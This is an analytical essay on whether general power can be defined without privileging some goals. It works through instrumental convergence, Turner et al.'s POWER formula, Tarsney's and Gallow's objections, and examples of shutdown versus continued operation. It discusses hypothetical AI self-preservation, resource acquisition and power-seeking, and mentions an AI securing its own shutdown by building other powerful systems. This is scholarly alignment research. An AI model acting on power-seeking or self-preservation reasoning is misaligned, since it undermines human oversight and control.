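# Whether general power can be defined without a privileged weighting of goals

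## What is general power, and why might it need a weighting of goals?

Power, in one common sense, is the ability to bring about what one wants. General power is how well placed a person, company or machine is to achieve goals in general, whatever its particular goals are. Money gives its owner general power because it buys many different things, and imprisonment reduces it. The notion comes up when economists compare menus of options and when political philosophers compare how free two people are.

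It also matters to researchers who worry about artificial intelligence. Their worry rests partly on the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some means, including power, are useful for a wide range of final goals. If so, an AI system might seek power even though nobody knows its final goals. The thesis is still disputed. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) splits it into the claim that power would help with a wide range of goals and the claim that a wide range of agents would pursue it. For example, money would help most people achieve their goals, but most people would not rob a bank to get it. Thorstad mainly disputes the step from the first claim to the second. But both claims refer to "a wide range", and nobody can check either without some way of telling a wide range from a narrow one.

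### Outcomes, goals and positions

An outcome is one of the possible results listed in the description of a situation. A goal is a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how good it is according to that goal. Goals in this sense can be very strange. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* allows for an agent that wants only to calculate more digits of π, or to put the Nike symbol on the face of the moon. A goal also covers everything the agent cares about. Someone who would like a bank's money but dislikes robbery has one goal, because a single utility function records how the two considerations trade off.

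A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, for instance a half chance of one and a half chance of another. A position is the situation an agent is in, described by the outcomes or lotteries it can bring about from there. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, values a position, for a given goal, by the best lottery on offer in it. Write L(P) for the lotteries available from position P, and u for the goal. Then

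V(P, u) = max Σ l(o) · u(o),

where the sum runs over outcomes o and the maximum over lotteries l in L(P). This is goal-relative power: how well a position serves one given goal.

Goal-relative power raises no problem of weighting, but it doesn't get anyone very far either. Gallow points out that if "power" means the ability to pursue your own ends without cost, more power is useful by definition, in the same way that cost-free birthday candles are never a drawback. And an observer who does not know an agent's ends does not know what power would look like for that agent. General power is meant to fill the gap. The obvious way to get it is to average goal-relative power over goals:

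G(P) = Σ w(u) · V(P, u),

with an integral in place of the sum where there are infinitely many goals. The function w is a weighting of goals, a measure or probability distribution saying how much each possible goal counts. The best-known formal measure in the AI literature, which Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, write in capitals as POWER, is a refined average of this kind. They note that its verdicts are sensitive to the choice of distribution.

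### Three positions

Suppose there are three possible outcomes, x, y and z. The holder of position A can secure either x or y, the holder of B can secure only z, and the holder of C can secure any of the three. There are just three goals, one for each outcome. The x-goal gives 1 to x and 0 to the others, and the y-goal and z-goal follow the same pattern. The weights of the x-, y- and z-goals are a, b and c, which add up to 1.

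| | A (x or y) | B (z only) | C (x, y or z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x-goal | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| y-goal | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| z-goal | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Average, equal weights | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Average, weights a, b, c | a + b | c | 1 |

With equal weights, A scores twice as high as B. But A's score, a + b, equals 1 − c, so B overtakes A when c exceeds one half, even if neither position changes. C scores at least as well as A and B under every weighting. It ties with A only when the z-goal has no weight, and with B only when that goal has all the weight.

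Real goals are seldom this simple. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) rejects goals that consist of a single end state as too specific for complex environments, and warns that a set of such goals behaves badly when the model of the world is made more detailed. Graded goals also change the scores. Suppose each goal gives x, y and z values drawn independently and uniformly from between 0 and 1, as in the simplest illustrations by Turner and colleagues. A's holder then gets the better of two draws, which averages 2/3, while B's holder gets a single draw, which averages 1/2, and C's average is 3/4. The order stays the same, but the gap between A and B is half what it was. The all-or-nothing version is still better for thinking about the problem because its weights are easy to see.

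### Why the number of goals settles nothing

It is tempting to avoid weights altogether and just count. Does A serve more goals than B, or fewer?

Counting goals is useless when the goals are graded. Gallow proves that whenever two acts differ in their expected consequences, infinitely many desires make each act more rational than the other. For example, a goal favours B if it assigns 1 to z and numbers below 1 to x and y, and it favours A if it assigns 1 to x and a number below 1 to z. There are infinitely many goals of each kind. The set of goals that favour A is the same size as the set of those that favour B, because the goals in one can be paired one to one with the goals in the other.

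The word "most" has the same problem with infinite sets. *Natural Density and The Quantifier 'Most'* (2019) examines what happens when "most" compares numbers of members in such sets. Half of an infinite number is that same infinite number, so under one of the two readings the paper considers, even "most As are As" is false for an infinite set. *Variable types for meaning assembly* (2012), a study of how "most" works in language, concludes that the word has little to do with number of members and concerns measure instead, since two infinite sets can match in number and differ in measure. A measure assigns sizes to parts of a set, as length does for parts of a line. Genericity, a topological notion of size listed in *Probability as typicality*, is another alternative to counting, but an average needs a measure.

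The measure must be chosen, and the choice can change whether most goals favour A. If the three numbers are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, z's is the highest a third of the time, so two thirds of goals favour A. If z's number is instead the highest of three such draws, while x and y still get one draw each, z has the highest of the five draws three times in five, so three fifths of goals favour B. Both procedures cover the same infinite set of goals, and neither rules out any region of it.

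### Three choices behind any score

Anyone who turns general power into a number has to decide which outcomes to list, how much each goal counts, and how to compare the satisfaction of different goals.

The list of outcomes comes first because the goals are functions on it. A finer description might split z into several outcomes, and a coarser one might merge x with y. Either would change the set of possible goals.

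The comparison between goals is easier to overlook. A utility function has no natural unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains that an agent's preferences fix its utility function only up to positive affine transformation, meaning that multiplying all the numbers by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, leaves the preferences they describe unchanged. The LessWrong article *utility function* gives an example in which the only meaningful information in the numbers is that the step from vanilla to chocolate ice cream is 60% as big as the step from no ice cream to vanilla. Doubling all the numbers or adding 5 to each changes no choice the agent would make.

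Changing the scale of a goal doesn't affect what a single agent prefers, but it can change an average over goals. If the weights in the example stay equal but the z-goal is scored from 0 to k instead of 0 to 1, A still scores 2/3 and B now scores k/3, so B is ahead whenever k is greater than 2. The z-goal still ranks the outcomes the same way and still has a weight of one third. Weight and scale affect the sum only through their product, so choosing the weights without choosing the scales doesn't determine how much each goal counts.

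Heitzig and Potham (2026) make all three choices explicitly in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. They want AI systems to protect human power, so they need to measure it. They start from a set of possible goals and define each goal as the set of world states in which it counts as attained. They measure satisfaction by the discounted probability that a person pursuing the goal would reach it. This probability always lies between 0 and 1, and they observe that this common range avoids both the missing unit and the "utility monster" whose unbounded utilities swamp everyone else's. They also require neutrality, meaning that a person's power may depend on how many goals are attainable to each degree, but not on which goals those are. One person's power is then the base-2 logarithm of the sum of these probabilities, each raised to an exponent ζ greater than 1. Someone who can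 attain any one of k goals for sure has log₂ k bits of power. Ignoring discounting, A has 1 bit, B has 0 and C has about 1.6.

Choosing the exponent ζ is a further decision about how to combine satisfactions. Suppose the holder of a position must accept a fair coin toss between x and y. Under plain averaging, this position ties with B, since a half plus a half is one. Heitzig and Potham recommend ζ = 2, which ranks the coin toss below B because the squares add up to only one half. They defend this as a preference for reliable attainment. That may well be the right preference, but the ranking still depends on someone holding it.

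Adding goals up equally still weights them, because it counts every listed goal once. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) show in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that the sum can also be read as a measure of how credible success is under a uniform prior, which treats every goal in the set as equally likely. They attribute such a prior to an observer trying to infer a person's goal from behaviour, since the machine that computes the score holds no belief about which goal the person has. That seems right about belief, but the sum still gives the goals equal weight. They also mention companion work on how a system that maximises such a score can game the choice of its own goal set, so the neutrality of an equal count depends on how the goals were chosen.

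### What would make a weighting privileged

Suppose two people agree on every fact about A and B, including what each position can secure, but disagree about which is more powerful because one gives the z-goal a weight of 0.3 and the other gives it 0.6. If there is a privileged weighting, at least one of them has made a mistake, either in reasoning or about what power is. Without one, they are answering different questions, and each may have a good reason for asking theirs. For example, a transport planner can reasonably weight destinations by how many passengers want to reach them, but that weighting comes from the planner's purpose and has no authority for other purposes.

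Physics offers an example of how a weighting could be privileged. Statistical mechanics explains the behaviour of gases by saying that most arrangements of their molecules behave that way. Because there are infinitely many arrangements, "most" has to be defined by a measure. *On the foundations of statistical mechanics* (2024) says this measure should be non-contrived, uniform and unchanged as the system evolves. *Justifying Typicality Measures of Boltzmannian Statistical Mechanics and Dynamical Systems* (2013) argues that the measure need not be unique, because all measures that meet the paper's premises give the same typical sets.

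This helps less with power than one might hope. The requirement that the measure stay the same over time relies on the laws of motion, and goals have no obvious counterpart to those laws. Rival measures also agree about what holds in very nearly all cases, whereas A's lead over B consists of figures like 1/3. *On the foundations of statistical mechanics* says that such a figure has no significance for a measure used only to express "most".

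Writers on AI goals also disagree about which measure is natural, even when they are all trying to model complete ignorance of what an agent wants. Gallow assumes that we can learn nothing about how well one outcome satisfies the agent from how well another does. Tarsney does not assume this, arguing that ignorance does not clearly justify it.

There are four possible responses. One is to do without a weighting and accept a partial ranking, which, unlike a complete one, leaves some pairs uncompared. C then ranks above both A and B, since it can secure everything they can, but A and B stay unranked against each other. A partial ranking requires no view about which goals matter, but it leaves a great many cases undecided. Tarsney concedes that one real option can rarely if ever secure everything another can, because most choices close off something that the alternatives leave open.

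Someone who wants a complete ranking may look for a neutral weighting, one that favours no outcome over any other. In the example, that means weighting the outcomes equally, which ranks A first. But it is hard to show that treating the listed outcomes equally is neutral in any broader sense.

The weights could instead come from values. If x and y are two brands of tea and z is recovery from an illness, many people would say that B's holder has more power, and would think it perverse for the two teas to count for more than the recovery. The judgement of power is then open to the same disputes as the judgement of worth.

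The remaining source of a weighting is evidence about which goals agents have. Heitzig and Potham suggest a version of this as an extension of their measure, replacing the plain sum with an expected value under a changing prior over goals. If 60% of the people who might occupy these positions want z, B scores 0.6 and A 0.4. Such a weighting is based on facts about a particular population, so the ranking of A and B could reverse when different people occupy them.

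## How do informal definitions of power assume a weighting without stating it?

The best-known claims about power and AI goals use ordinary words, without a formula or an explicit weighting. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, summarizes the usual case as the idea that power is valuable to agents with many different goals. Other writers say "most goals", "almost all goals" or "a wide range of goals". Such claims are true under some weightings and false under others, and each writer's examples show roughly which goals they had in mind.

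### Four statements and their examples

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave one of the earliest statements of the idea in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), where he argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design" will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless something explicitly counteracts the tendency. In a talk on the paper (*AGI-08 Talk*, 2009), he listed the resources as space, time, free energy and matter, and said that having more of them helps with "almost all goals". His running example is a chess robot, whose goal in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) is to win as many games as possible against good players. That goal has no upper limit, lasts as long as there are opponents, and takes a lot of computation. The claim about "almost all goals" is true if goals like this one have most of the weight.

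Omohundro does consider goals that don't fit. One example is a system whose goal is to have its stored utility function read zero for as long as possible. It would do best by overwriting that goal, so it has no reason to preserve it. He sets the case aside as very obscure and probably not something we would want to design. This gives the goal a low weight because designers are unlikely to choose it, which is a fair reason. But designers' choices don't obviously favour goals like the chess robot's, since people also design machines to run short errands.

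The "Pathological Cases" in LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* include an AI that wants to use as few resources as possible and another that wants to be as unintelligent as possible. The article calls their goals "relatively specific". It is hard to see why using as few resources as possible is more specific than making as many paperclips as possible, since each goal ranks every outcome by a single quantity.

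Later authors usually quote the version in Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), where he writes that some instrumental values would make an agent's success more likely "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". His sample goals are deliberately alien: counting the grains of sand on Boracay, calculating decimals of π indefinitely, and maximising the number of paperclips in the part of the universe the agent can affect. Their subjects differ, but extra matter and computation would help with all of them. Bostrom notes that even an agent that wants just 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources to check and recheck its count, provided that doing so had no relevant drawback. A set of goals can therefore cover many subjects and still be narrow in the respect that determines whether resources are useful.

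"A wide range of situations" also needs a weighting. Bostrom is fairly open about which situations he means. His argument for unlimited resource acquisition is about an agent with mature technology and no serious rivals, and he says such acquisition may not be worthwhile for agents that lack easy ways to gather resources or have equally powerful competitors. Weighting situations may be harder than weighting goals. Gallow is willing to spread probabilities over every possible desire but knows of no natural way to spread them over every possible decision.

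Tarsney points out that neither of these accounts makes much explicit use of the word "power". The word is central to Carlsmith (2022), *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which says that power is extremely useful for accomplishing objectives, "almost by definition". Carlsmith adds that an agent pursuing problematic objectives will generally have an incentive, other things equal, to gain and keep power. His examples are better technology and more resources, which he says tend to be useful.

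"Almost by definition" is right about goal-relative power without any weighting of goals. The claim that particular things "tend to be useful" is true only if the goals they help with have enough weight. Someone reading the two remarks together can easily assume that the second is as certain as the first.

Turner and colleagues start from what they call the dispositional view, that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. They take it from Sattarov's *Power and Technology*, a philosophical book that draws on social and political theory, where the goals are those of people living in societies. Their own informal examples, that "money is power" and that a physically restrained person has little of it, are also about people. But their formal definition replaces the range of goals with a probability distribution over reward functions, which score the states an agent can be in. Any distribution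 with bounded rewards is allowed, including one that puts all the weight on a single goal. The formal definition improves on the informal one by making the weighting explicit, but it does not require the range to be wide or the goals to be human.

### Money, staying alive and computing power

Omohundro's chess robot wants money to buy chess books and hire tutors. This assumes a market for both, and on a desert island the money would be useless to the robot. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, describes the same background for energy, whose owner can use some directly, sell the surplus, and spend the proceeds on whatever the goal requires. The owner's particular goal matters much less when there is a market like this.

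Some things are not for sale even in a rich economy, so money doesn't help a man who wants only his brother's sincere forgiveness. If x and y are for sale and z is not, a rich person is in something like position A, and how much general power the money gives depends on the weight of the z-goal. The range of goods on sale is also not a neutral sample of possible outcomes. Sellers stock what enough people will pay for, so saying that money buys "almost anything" already reflects the goals of people with money.

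In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro's argument for staying alive has an explicit condition: it applies to a system whose goal is to play good chess if "being turned off means that you play no chess". Bostrom similarly assumes a final goal that "extends some way into the future". Such conditions are easily left out. *Instrumental Convergence*, from the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that if an artificial superintelligence doesn't survive, "whatever goals it has" will likely go unachieved.

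Survival doesn't serve every goal an agent might have. Gallow describes an agent whose only goal is suicide and who can act on it immediately. An agent that cares only about what happens before midnight also gains nothing by surviving past then. Survival matters less, too, if someone else will carry on the work. Bostrom observes that software which can copy itself need not care about any particular copy, and LessWrong Wiki describes a hypothetical case in which two AIs have the same goals and the weaker one destroys itself to make way for the stronger.

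In the earlier example with three positions, let z be the outcome in which the system is off, and let x and y be things it could do while running. Shutdown puts the system in position B, and continuing to run puts it in A. Omohundro's condition gives z the lowest possible score, which excludes the z-goal from the comparison. If the system could also switch itself off later without losing anything, running would amount to position C, which serves every goal at least as well as B, so no weighting would be needed. But a system that wants to be off now loses something by waiting.

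Computing power is considered useful because more of it lets a system run its algorithms faster or for longer. If Anyone Builds It's *Wouldn't AI only care about the digital realm?* defends a broader version of this point. People have no innate love of copper or silage, yet they use both to get things they do care about, and an AI that cared only about digital things would likewise find uses for matter and energy. This argument is convincing for an AI that wants more of something. It is much less convincing for Gallow's example of an agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible, because stopping to acquire better hardware would delay the delivery.

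Bostrom allows for exceptions of this kind. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little need for intelligence of its own. Mechanised looms made textile production more efficient, but handloom weavers who expected their skills to lose value may have had good reasons to oppose them. He concludes that anyone who calls better technology a convergent goal must judge its costs and benefits by "some specified agents' final values". This is a substantial concession, because it makes a technology's value depend on which goals are specified.

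### Gallow's dilemma

Gallow presents a dilemma for anyone who wants to define power and then say that it is useful. One half is the earlier point that power with no downside for the agent is useful by definition. We can't use that tautology to predict what an agent with unknown ends will do, since those ends also determine what it counts as a downside. There is also no reason to assume that if the agent had more of this kind of power, humanity would have less.

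Suppose instead that power means having more options. Carlsmith himself suggests that "options-seeking" might be a less misleading term than "power-seeking". Whether power is useful is then an open question, and Gallow thinks it sometimes isn't. Choosing among more options takes more deliberation, so it can be rational to prefer a curated list, and having more options than other people can cause resentment and competition. In bargaining, a buyer who publicly and irrevocably rules out paying more than a certain price has fewer options, and may get a better deal because of it.

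One could reply that these are side effects, and it's true that an extra option can't hurt if its holder can ignore it at no cost. But what counts as a cost still depends on the goal, and the same phrase, "at no cost", made the other definition a tautology.

Averaging over goals avoids only part of Gallow's dilemma. General power is still useful by definition, because a position with a higher average serves goals better on average under the chosen weighting. But the claims that money or computing power raises the average, and that the weighting resembles the goals of the agent in question, are not true by definition. They have predictive content and need separate arguments. The dilemma is therefore a problem for anyone who expects the definition alone to predict behaviour, but it doesn't rule out defining general power.

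### What it is to promote a goal

Sharadin finds a different gap in the informal argument. Bostrom needs the premise that acquiring extreme levels of resources would promote almost any goals a superintelligent agent might have. On the obvious reading, an action promotes a goal if it raises the chance of success above some baseline, but that baseline is surprisingly hard to specify.

Sharadin tries three baselines on a job-seeking academic called Artie:

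- **Doing nothing.** Suppose Artie will get a job only by doing nothing. Doing nothing can't make success likelier than doing nothing does, so on this view it doesn't promote getting the job, though it plainly does.
- **Not doing the action in question.** Writing to the head of department would guarantee the job. But if Artie didn't do that, Artie would write to the dean, which would also guarantee it. Writing to the head then makes no difference to the probability and doesn't count as promoting anything.
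- **The situation just before the action.** Artie has an 88% chance of deciding to publish regularly, 10% of publishing sporadically and 2% of never publishing. The chances of tenure are 95%, 75% and 0.1% respectively, which makes about 91% overall. Deciding to publish sporadically lowers this to 75%, so it counts as working against tenure, even though it is far better than not publishing.

The remedy is to name the alternative. Doing φ rather than ψ promotes a goal g when

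Pr(g | φ) > Pr(g | ψ).

The claim that acquiring resources promotes almost any goal is then incomplete until someone says what the agent would do instead. Sharadin argues that this account undermines Bostrom's argument, and that the main rival account, which explains promotion in terms of fit, doesn't support it either. A defender of Bostrom could still name a contrast, such as gathering easily obtained resources rather than leaving them idle, and the completed claim might well be true for many goals.

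Defining promotion is a separate problem from weighting goals, because it arises even when there is only one goal. Solving it also leaves the weighting open. If we know that being in A rather than B promotes the x-goal and the y-goal but not the z-goal, we still don't know how much the z-goal counts. Promotion is the easier problem when comparing two positions, because the alternative is already given. It is more serious when predicting behaviour, because an agent may have many alternatives that nobody has listed.

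### Can a shared sense of ordinary goals fill the gap?

People can reasonably say that money is power without giving a probability distribution over goals. Many useful words rely on an unstated set of purposes. A doctor can call a patient healthy without deciding how much hearing counts against walking, and a penknife is useful even though nobody has weighted the jobs it might do. People want broadly similar things, so almost any weighting they would accept gives the same answer in clear cases. Sharadin mentions a related idea in political philosophy, John Rawls's "primary goods", which rational people would want whatever their conception of a good life.

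This defence works well for human beings. Bostrom argues that human minds are very similar compared with the range of possible minds, even those of people as different as the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill. He says that even an intelligent alien would probably have evolved to care about things like food, injury and predators, but an AI need not care about any of them. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Anyone who relies on that thesis can't also assume that an AI's goals will be ordinary.

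A better defence for such agents comes from physics. Bostrom argues that with mature technology an agent could process basic resources "to serve almost any goal". This argument doesn't require the agent to resemble us, and it covers paperclips and digits of π as easily as human lives. It works for goals that involve making, computing or guarding a great deal of something for a long time, which is enough to cause concern about an AI with such a goal. But it doesn't work for the milk delivery, or for the goal of using as few resources as possible. The physics therefore supports "almost any goal" only if open-ended goals have nearly all the weight.

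AI systems might have fairly ordinary goals because people train them to do ordinary work. Gallow accepts that training an AI for a task makes it more likely to want to do that task, but sets this aside to study randomly chosen desires. Taking training into account would bring back some of the shared background that the informal definitions need. It would also give more weight to errands like fetching the milk, for which a great deal of extra power is no use.

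## Can a change of weighting reverse which position is more powerful?

Fairly ordinary changes of weighting can reverse which position is more powerful. In the example with three positions, B overtakes A once the z-goal has more than half the weight. That example has only three all-or-nothing goals, but rankings can also reverse under POWER, a more careful measure proposed by Turner and colleagues that accounts for time, chance and planning.

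### Calculating POWER

Turner and colleagues describe the agent's world as a Markov decision process, which has a finite set of states and actions that move the agent between them, sometimes with random results. A reward function R gives each state a number, and the agent collects that number at every time step it spends there. States represent positions, and reward functions represent goals.

The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less later rewards count. A reward k steps away counts γ^k times as much as an immediate one. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much. An agent with γ close to 1 is very patient. The optimal value V*_R(s, γ) is the largest discounted total reward that any plan starting from state s can be expected to collect.

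The definition is then

POWER_D(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)],

where E is the average over reward functions R drawn from a probability distribution D. So D is the weighting of goals.

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent collects that reward just for starting in s, which it had no control over. If an agent starts in a state with reward 1 and then moves permanently to a state with reward 0, its optimal value is 1 even though it can't influence anything. Subtracting R(s) makes its POWER 0.

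The discounted weights of all future steps add up to γ/(1 − γ), which is 9 at γ = 0.9 and 99 at γ = 0.99, and grows without limit as γ approaches 1. The factor at the front, (1 − γ)/γ, rescales the weights so that they add up to 1, which makes POWER a weighted average of the rewards the agent will collect in future. POWER therefore lies between 0 and 1 if all rewards do.

Turner and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that can enter a left room, enter a right room, or shut down, and can't return from any of them. Each state's reward is an independent, uniform draw between 0 and 1.

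- **Shutdown.** The agent stays in one state for ever, so its future reward is whatever that state is worth. The average is 1/2.
- **Right room.** The agent can stay where it is, or move once to a second state and stay there. It gets the better of two draws, which averages 2/3.
- **Left room.** The agent can stay where it is, but it can visit the second state only on every other step. Call the rewards of the two states a and b. If a is larger, the agent stays and averages a. If b is larger, it alternates and averages (b + γa)/(1 + γ). Both cases fit the expression (max(a, b) + γa)/(1 + γ), so the POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.59 at γ = 0.9.

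The right room comes first, then the left room, then shutdown, which is the order most people would expect.

Using V* assumes that the agent always finds the best plan. Turner and colleagues point out that some plan has you choosing the winning lottery ticket, but it would be strange to say that you have the power to win the lottery. They therefore define a second version of POWER, based on the best plan the agent knows about, and the order of two positions can depend on which version is used. In their example, one path leads to two final states that are easy to find. Another leads to three, but two of these can each be reached only by finding one action among an astronomical number of others. With uniform rewards, a very patient agent that knows everything scores 2/3 on the first path and 3/4 on the second. An equally patient agent that hasn't found the two hidden actions still scores 2/3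 on the first path but only 1/2 on the second. The order reverses although the weighting is the same, so not every disagreement about power comes from a disagreement about goals.

### Weightings that favour shutdown

Turner and colleagues concede that the choice of D, the distribution over reward functions, can also reverse which position is more powerful. If D puts all its weight on a reward function that gives 1 to shutdown and 0 to everything else, shutdown has the highest possible POWER.

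| POWER at γ = 0.9 | Independent uniform rewards | 1 for shutdown, 0 elsewhere | 3 for shutdown, 2 in left room, 1 in right room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | 0.50 | 1 | 3 |
| Left room | 0.59 | 0 | 2 |
| Right room | 0.67 | 0 | 1 |

The last column uses a single reward function from Thorstad, for an imagined agent that cares about what happens in the rooms but values shutdown more. This function puts the positions in exactly the opposite order to uniform rewards.

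Such goals can reverse the ranking without having all the weight. Suppose D picks the shutdown-only reward function with probability p, and independent uniform rewards otherwise. Shutdown then scores p + (1 − p)/2 and the right room scores (1 − p) · 2/3, so shutdown is ahead whenever p is greater than 1/7, or about 14%. The threshold is this low because shutdown leads by 1 under the shutdown-only goal, whereas the right room leads by only 1/6 on average under uniform rewards.

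This kind of reversal does need goals that favour shutdown, and those are unusual. Most ways of swapping the numbers in Thorstad's reward function between states would make the agent avoid shutdown, but Thorstad argues that this doesn't make an agent with his original function a fluke. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers describes someone who would rather rob her, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have been that person. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more swaps that favour crime, without making him any more likely to commit a crime. He thinks the same could hold for an AI that is good at learning values and has had reasonable training. This is a good argument against inferring an agent's likely goals from the number of possible swaps, though it doesn't show that goals favouring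 shutdown are common.

Designers might also create such goals on purpose. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) discusses giving an AI the primary goal of being turned off, as a failsafe in case the AI turns out more powerful than expected. The designers would make shutdown hard for the AI to achieve and give it a secondary objective, or promise to turn it off once it had done another job reasonably well. An AI too weak to shut itself down would then have a reason to do the work. If many developers did this, a weighting based on the goals of real AI systems would give shutdown considerable weight.

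Even then, the goal of being off might not favour the shutdown state as clearly as the table suggests. The same paper warns that such an AI might first create other powerful systems to make sure it stayed off. The two-room example assumes that shutdown is permanent, so the agent gains nothing from such precautions.

For some pairs of states, no change of weighting can reverse which has more POWER, and for others the difference is always small. The starting state has at least as much POWER as shutdown under every distribution, because the agent can shut down on its next step. Turner and colleagues also prove that if the agent can move between two states in one step, in both directions, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99 that is 0.01, whatever the weighting. For a patient agent, then, the choice of weighting matters most when a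 move is hard to undo.

Turner and colleagues respond that most of the distributions produced by swapping rewards between states still favour the rooms. Their claim is about how many weightings agree, and shutdown still ranks first under a weighting that favours it.

### Weightings that favour no outcome

The weightings that put shutdown first all treat one outcome as special, which an observer who knows nothing about what an agent wants has no reason to do. Tarsney proves that even symmetric weightings, which stay the same when outcomes swap places, don't all agree with one another.

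With four outcomes, his example works like a raffle. A hat contains one ticket for each outcome, and someone will draw one at random. The holder of Position 1 may remove one ticket, which gives each of the other three outcomes a probability of 1/3. The holder of Position 2 may add two copies of one ticket, which raises that outcome's probability to 1/2 and lowers the others to 1/6 each.

| Goal | Position 1 (remove a ticket) | Position 2 (add two copies) |
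|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Tarsney describes agents with the first kind of goal as easy to please. They are happy with almost any outcome, so they want protection against the one bad one. Agents with the second kind are hard to please and want to make the one good outcome as likely as possible.

A weighting that covers only the easy-to-please goals, with each outcome equally likely to be the bad one, is symmetric and puts Position 1 ahead. A weighting that covers only the hard-to-please goals, with each outcome equally likely to be the good one, is also symmetric but puts Position 2 ahead. An observer who knows nothing about which outcomes an agent wants therefore cannot rank the positions without knowing something about how many outcomes would satisfy the agent.

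Each of these weightings leaves out nearly all possible goals, whereas Tarsney's conditions for a randomly generated goal require some probability for every region of possible utility functions. Giving all the missing goals a tiny share of the probability meets that requirement without changing the order. Tarsney concludes that no complete ranking of positions can guarantee that an agent with a randomly generated goal is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked of two positions as the lower. A notion of power derived from first principles alone will either leave some pairs unranked or fail to predict what such agents choose.

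Tarsney mentions one natural candidate for a complete measure. It averages, over every set of outcomes, the highest probability that the holder of a position can give to that set. Four outcomes form 16 sets, counting the empty one, and both positions average about 0.65. They tie because the sets with one member correspond to the hard-to-please goals and the sets with three members to the easy-to-please ones, and there are four of each. So this measure has its own weighting, which happens to balance the two kinds of goal.

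The reversal doesn't depend on the all-or-nothing goals, which just make the arithmetic simple. For any goal, Position 1 gives a third of the total utility of the three best outcomes. Position 2 gives half the utility of the best outcome plus a sixth of the utility of each of the other three. Position 1 is therefore better exactly when the two middle utilities add up to more than the best and the worst together.

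Suppose two diners with reasonable tastes value the same four restaurants differently. The restaurants are worth 0, 0.6, 0.6 and 1 to the first diner, and 0, 0.4, 0.4 and 1 to the second. The first diner does better in Position 1, by 0.73 to 0.70, and the second does better in Position 2, by 0.63 to 0.60.

Independent uniform utilities sit exactly on the boundary. Four such draws average 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 in order of size. Position 1 therefore scores

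(0.4 + 0.6 + 0.8)/3 = 0.6,

and Position 2 scores

0.8/2 + (0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6)/6 = 0.6.

Small changes to the weighting break the tie. If every utility is the square root of a uniform draw, Position 1 leads by 0.753 to 0.741. If every utility is the square of a uniform draw, Position 2 leads by 0.444 to 0.422. Both weightings are symmetric, and neither excludes any region of goals. Taking roots or squares keeps each goal's ranking of the four outcomes and changes only how good the middling outcomes are compared with the extremes. The leads are small, and someone who needs only a rough comparison could treat all three cases as ties.

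The exact tie also occurs only with four outcomes. In Tarsney's general version, the holder of Position 1 removes one of n tickets, and the holder of Position 2 adds two copies of one of them. With uniform utilities, Position 1 leads by 0.625 to 0.6 for three outcomes, and Position 2 leads by 0.595 to 0.583 for five.

Tarsney also contrasts two kinds of agent. One finds most outcomes about equally good, with a few far better or worse, and will want control over those few. The other finds half the outcomes good and half bad, and will mainly want to be sure of getting an outcome in the good half. Which kind is more common depends on the process that produces agents' goals, and symmetry does not determine that process.

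### Changing the numbers without changing the goals

Changing the scale of one goal can reverse the order in the raffle, as it did for A and B. With two equally weighted goals, one easy to satisfy and one hard, Positions 1 and 2 both have an average utility of 2/3. Multiplying the hard goal's utilities by ten puts Position 2 ahead, by 2.92 to 2.17, while multiplying the easy goal's by ten puts Position 1 ahead, by 5.17 to 4.42.

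The obvious remedy is to put all goals on a common scale, but more than one scale sounds fair. One sets each goal's worst outcome to 0 and its best to 1. Another keeps the worst outcome at 0 but makes each goal's utilities add up to 1. Under the second scale, the hard-to-please goal's utilities stay the same, while the easy-to-please goal's three good outcomes get 1/3 each. Position 2 then leads by 0.39 to 0.33. People who agree on the goals and weight them equally can therefore still disagree about which position is more powerful because they chose different scales.

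Changing the exponent ζ that Heitzig and Potham apply to each probability of success can also reverse which position is more powerful. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* compares someone who can choose between two certain outcomes with someone who can choose between two coin tosses, which have four possible results in total. With this exponent applied, the probabilities sum to 2 for the first person and 4 · (1/2)^ζ for the second. At ζ = 2 the first person leads by 2 to 1, while at ζ = 1/2 the second leads by about 2.8 to 2.

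The paper uses an exponent above 1 so that a robot maximising the measure has a reason to reduce uncertainty for people. Someone who cared more about keeping many results possible could choose an exponent below 1. This change can reverse which of the two people being compared is more powerful, even if neither has an unusual goal.

### When averages and majorities disagree

Comparing majorities avoids the problem of scales. This method compares the share of the weight on goals that favour each position, rather than average utilities. Multiplying a goal's utilities by ten doesn't change which position it favours, so the shares stay the same. In the raffle example, each position is favoured by one of the two goals, whatever the multiplier.

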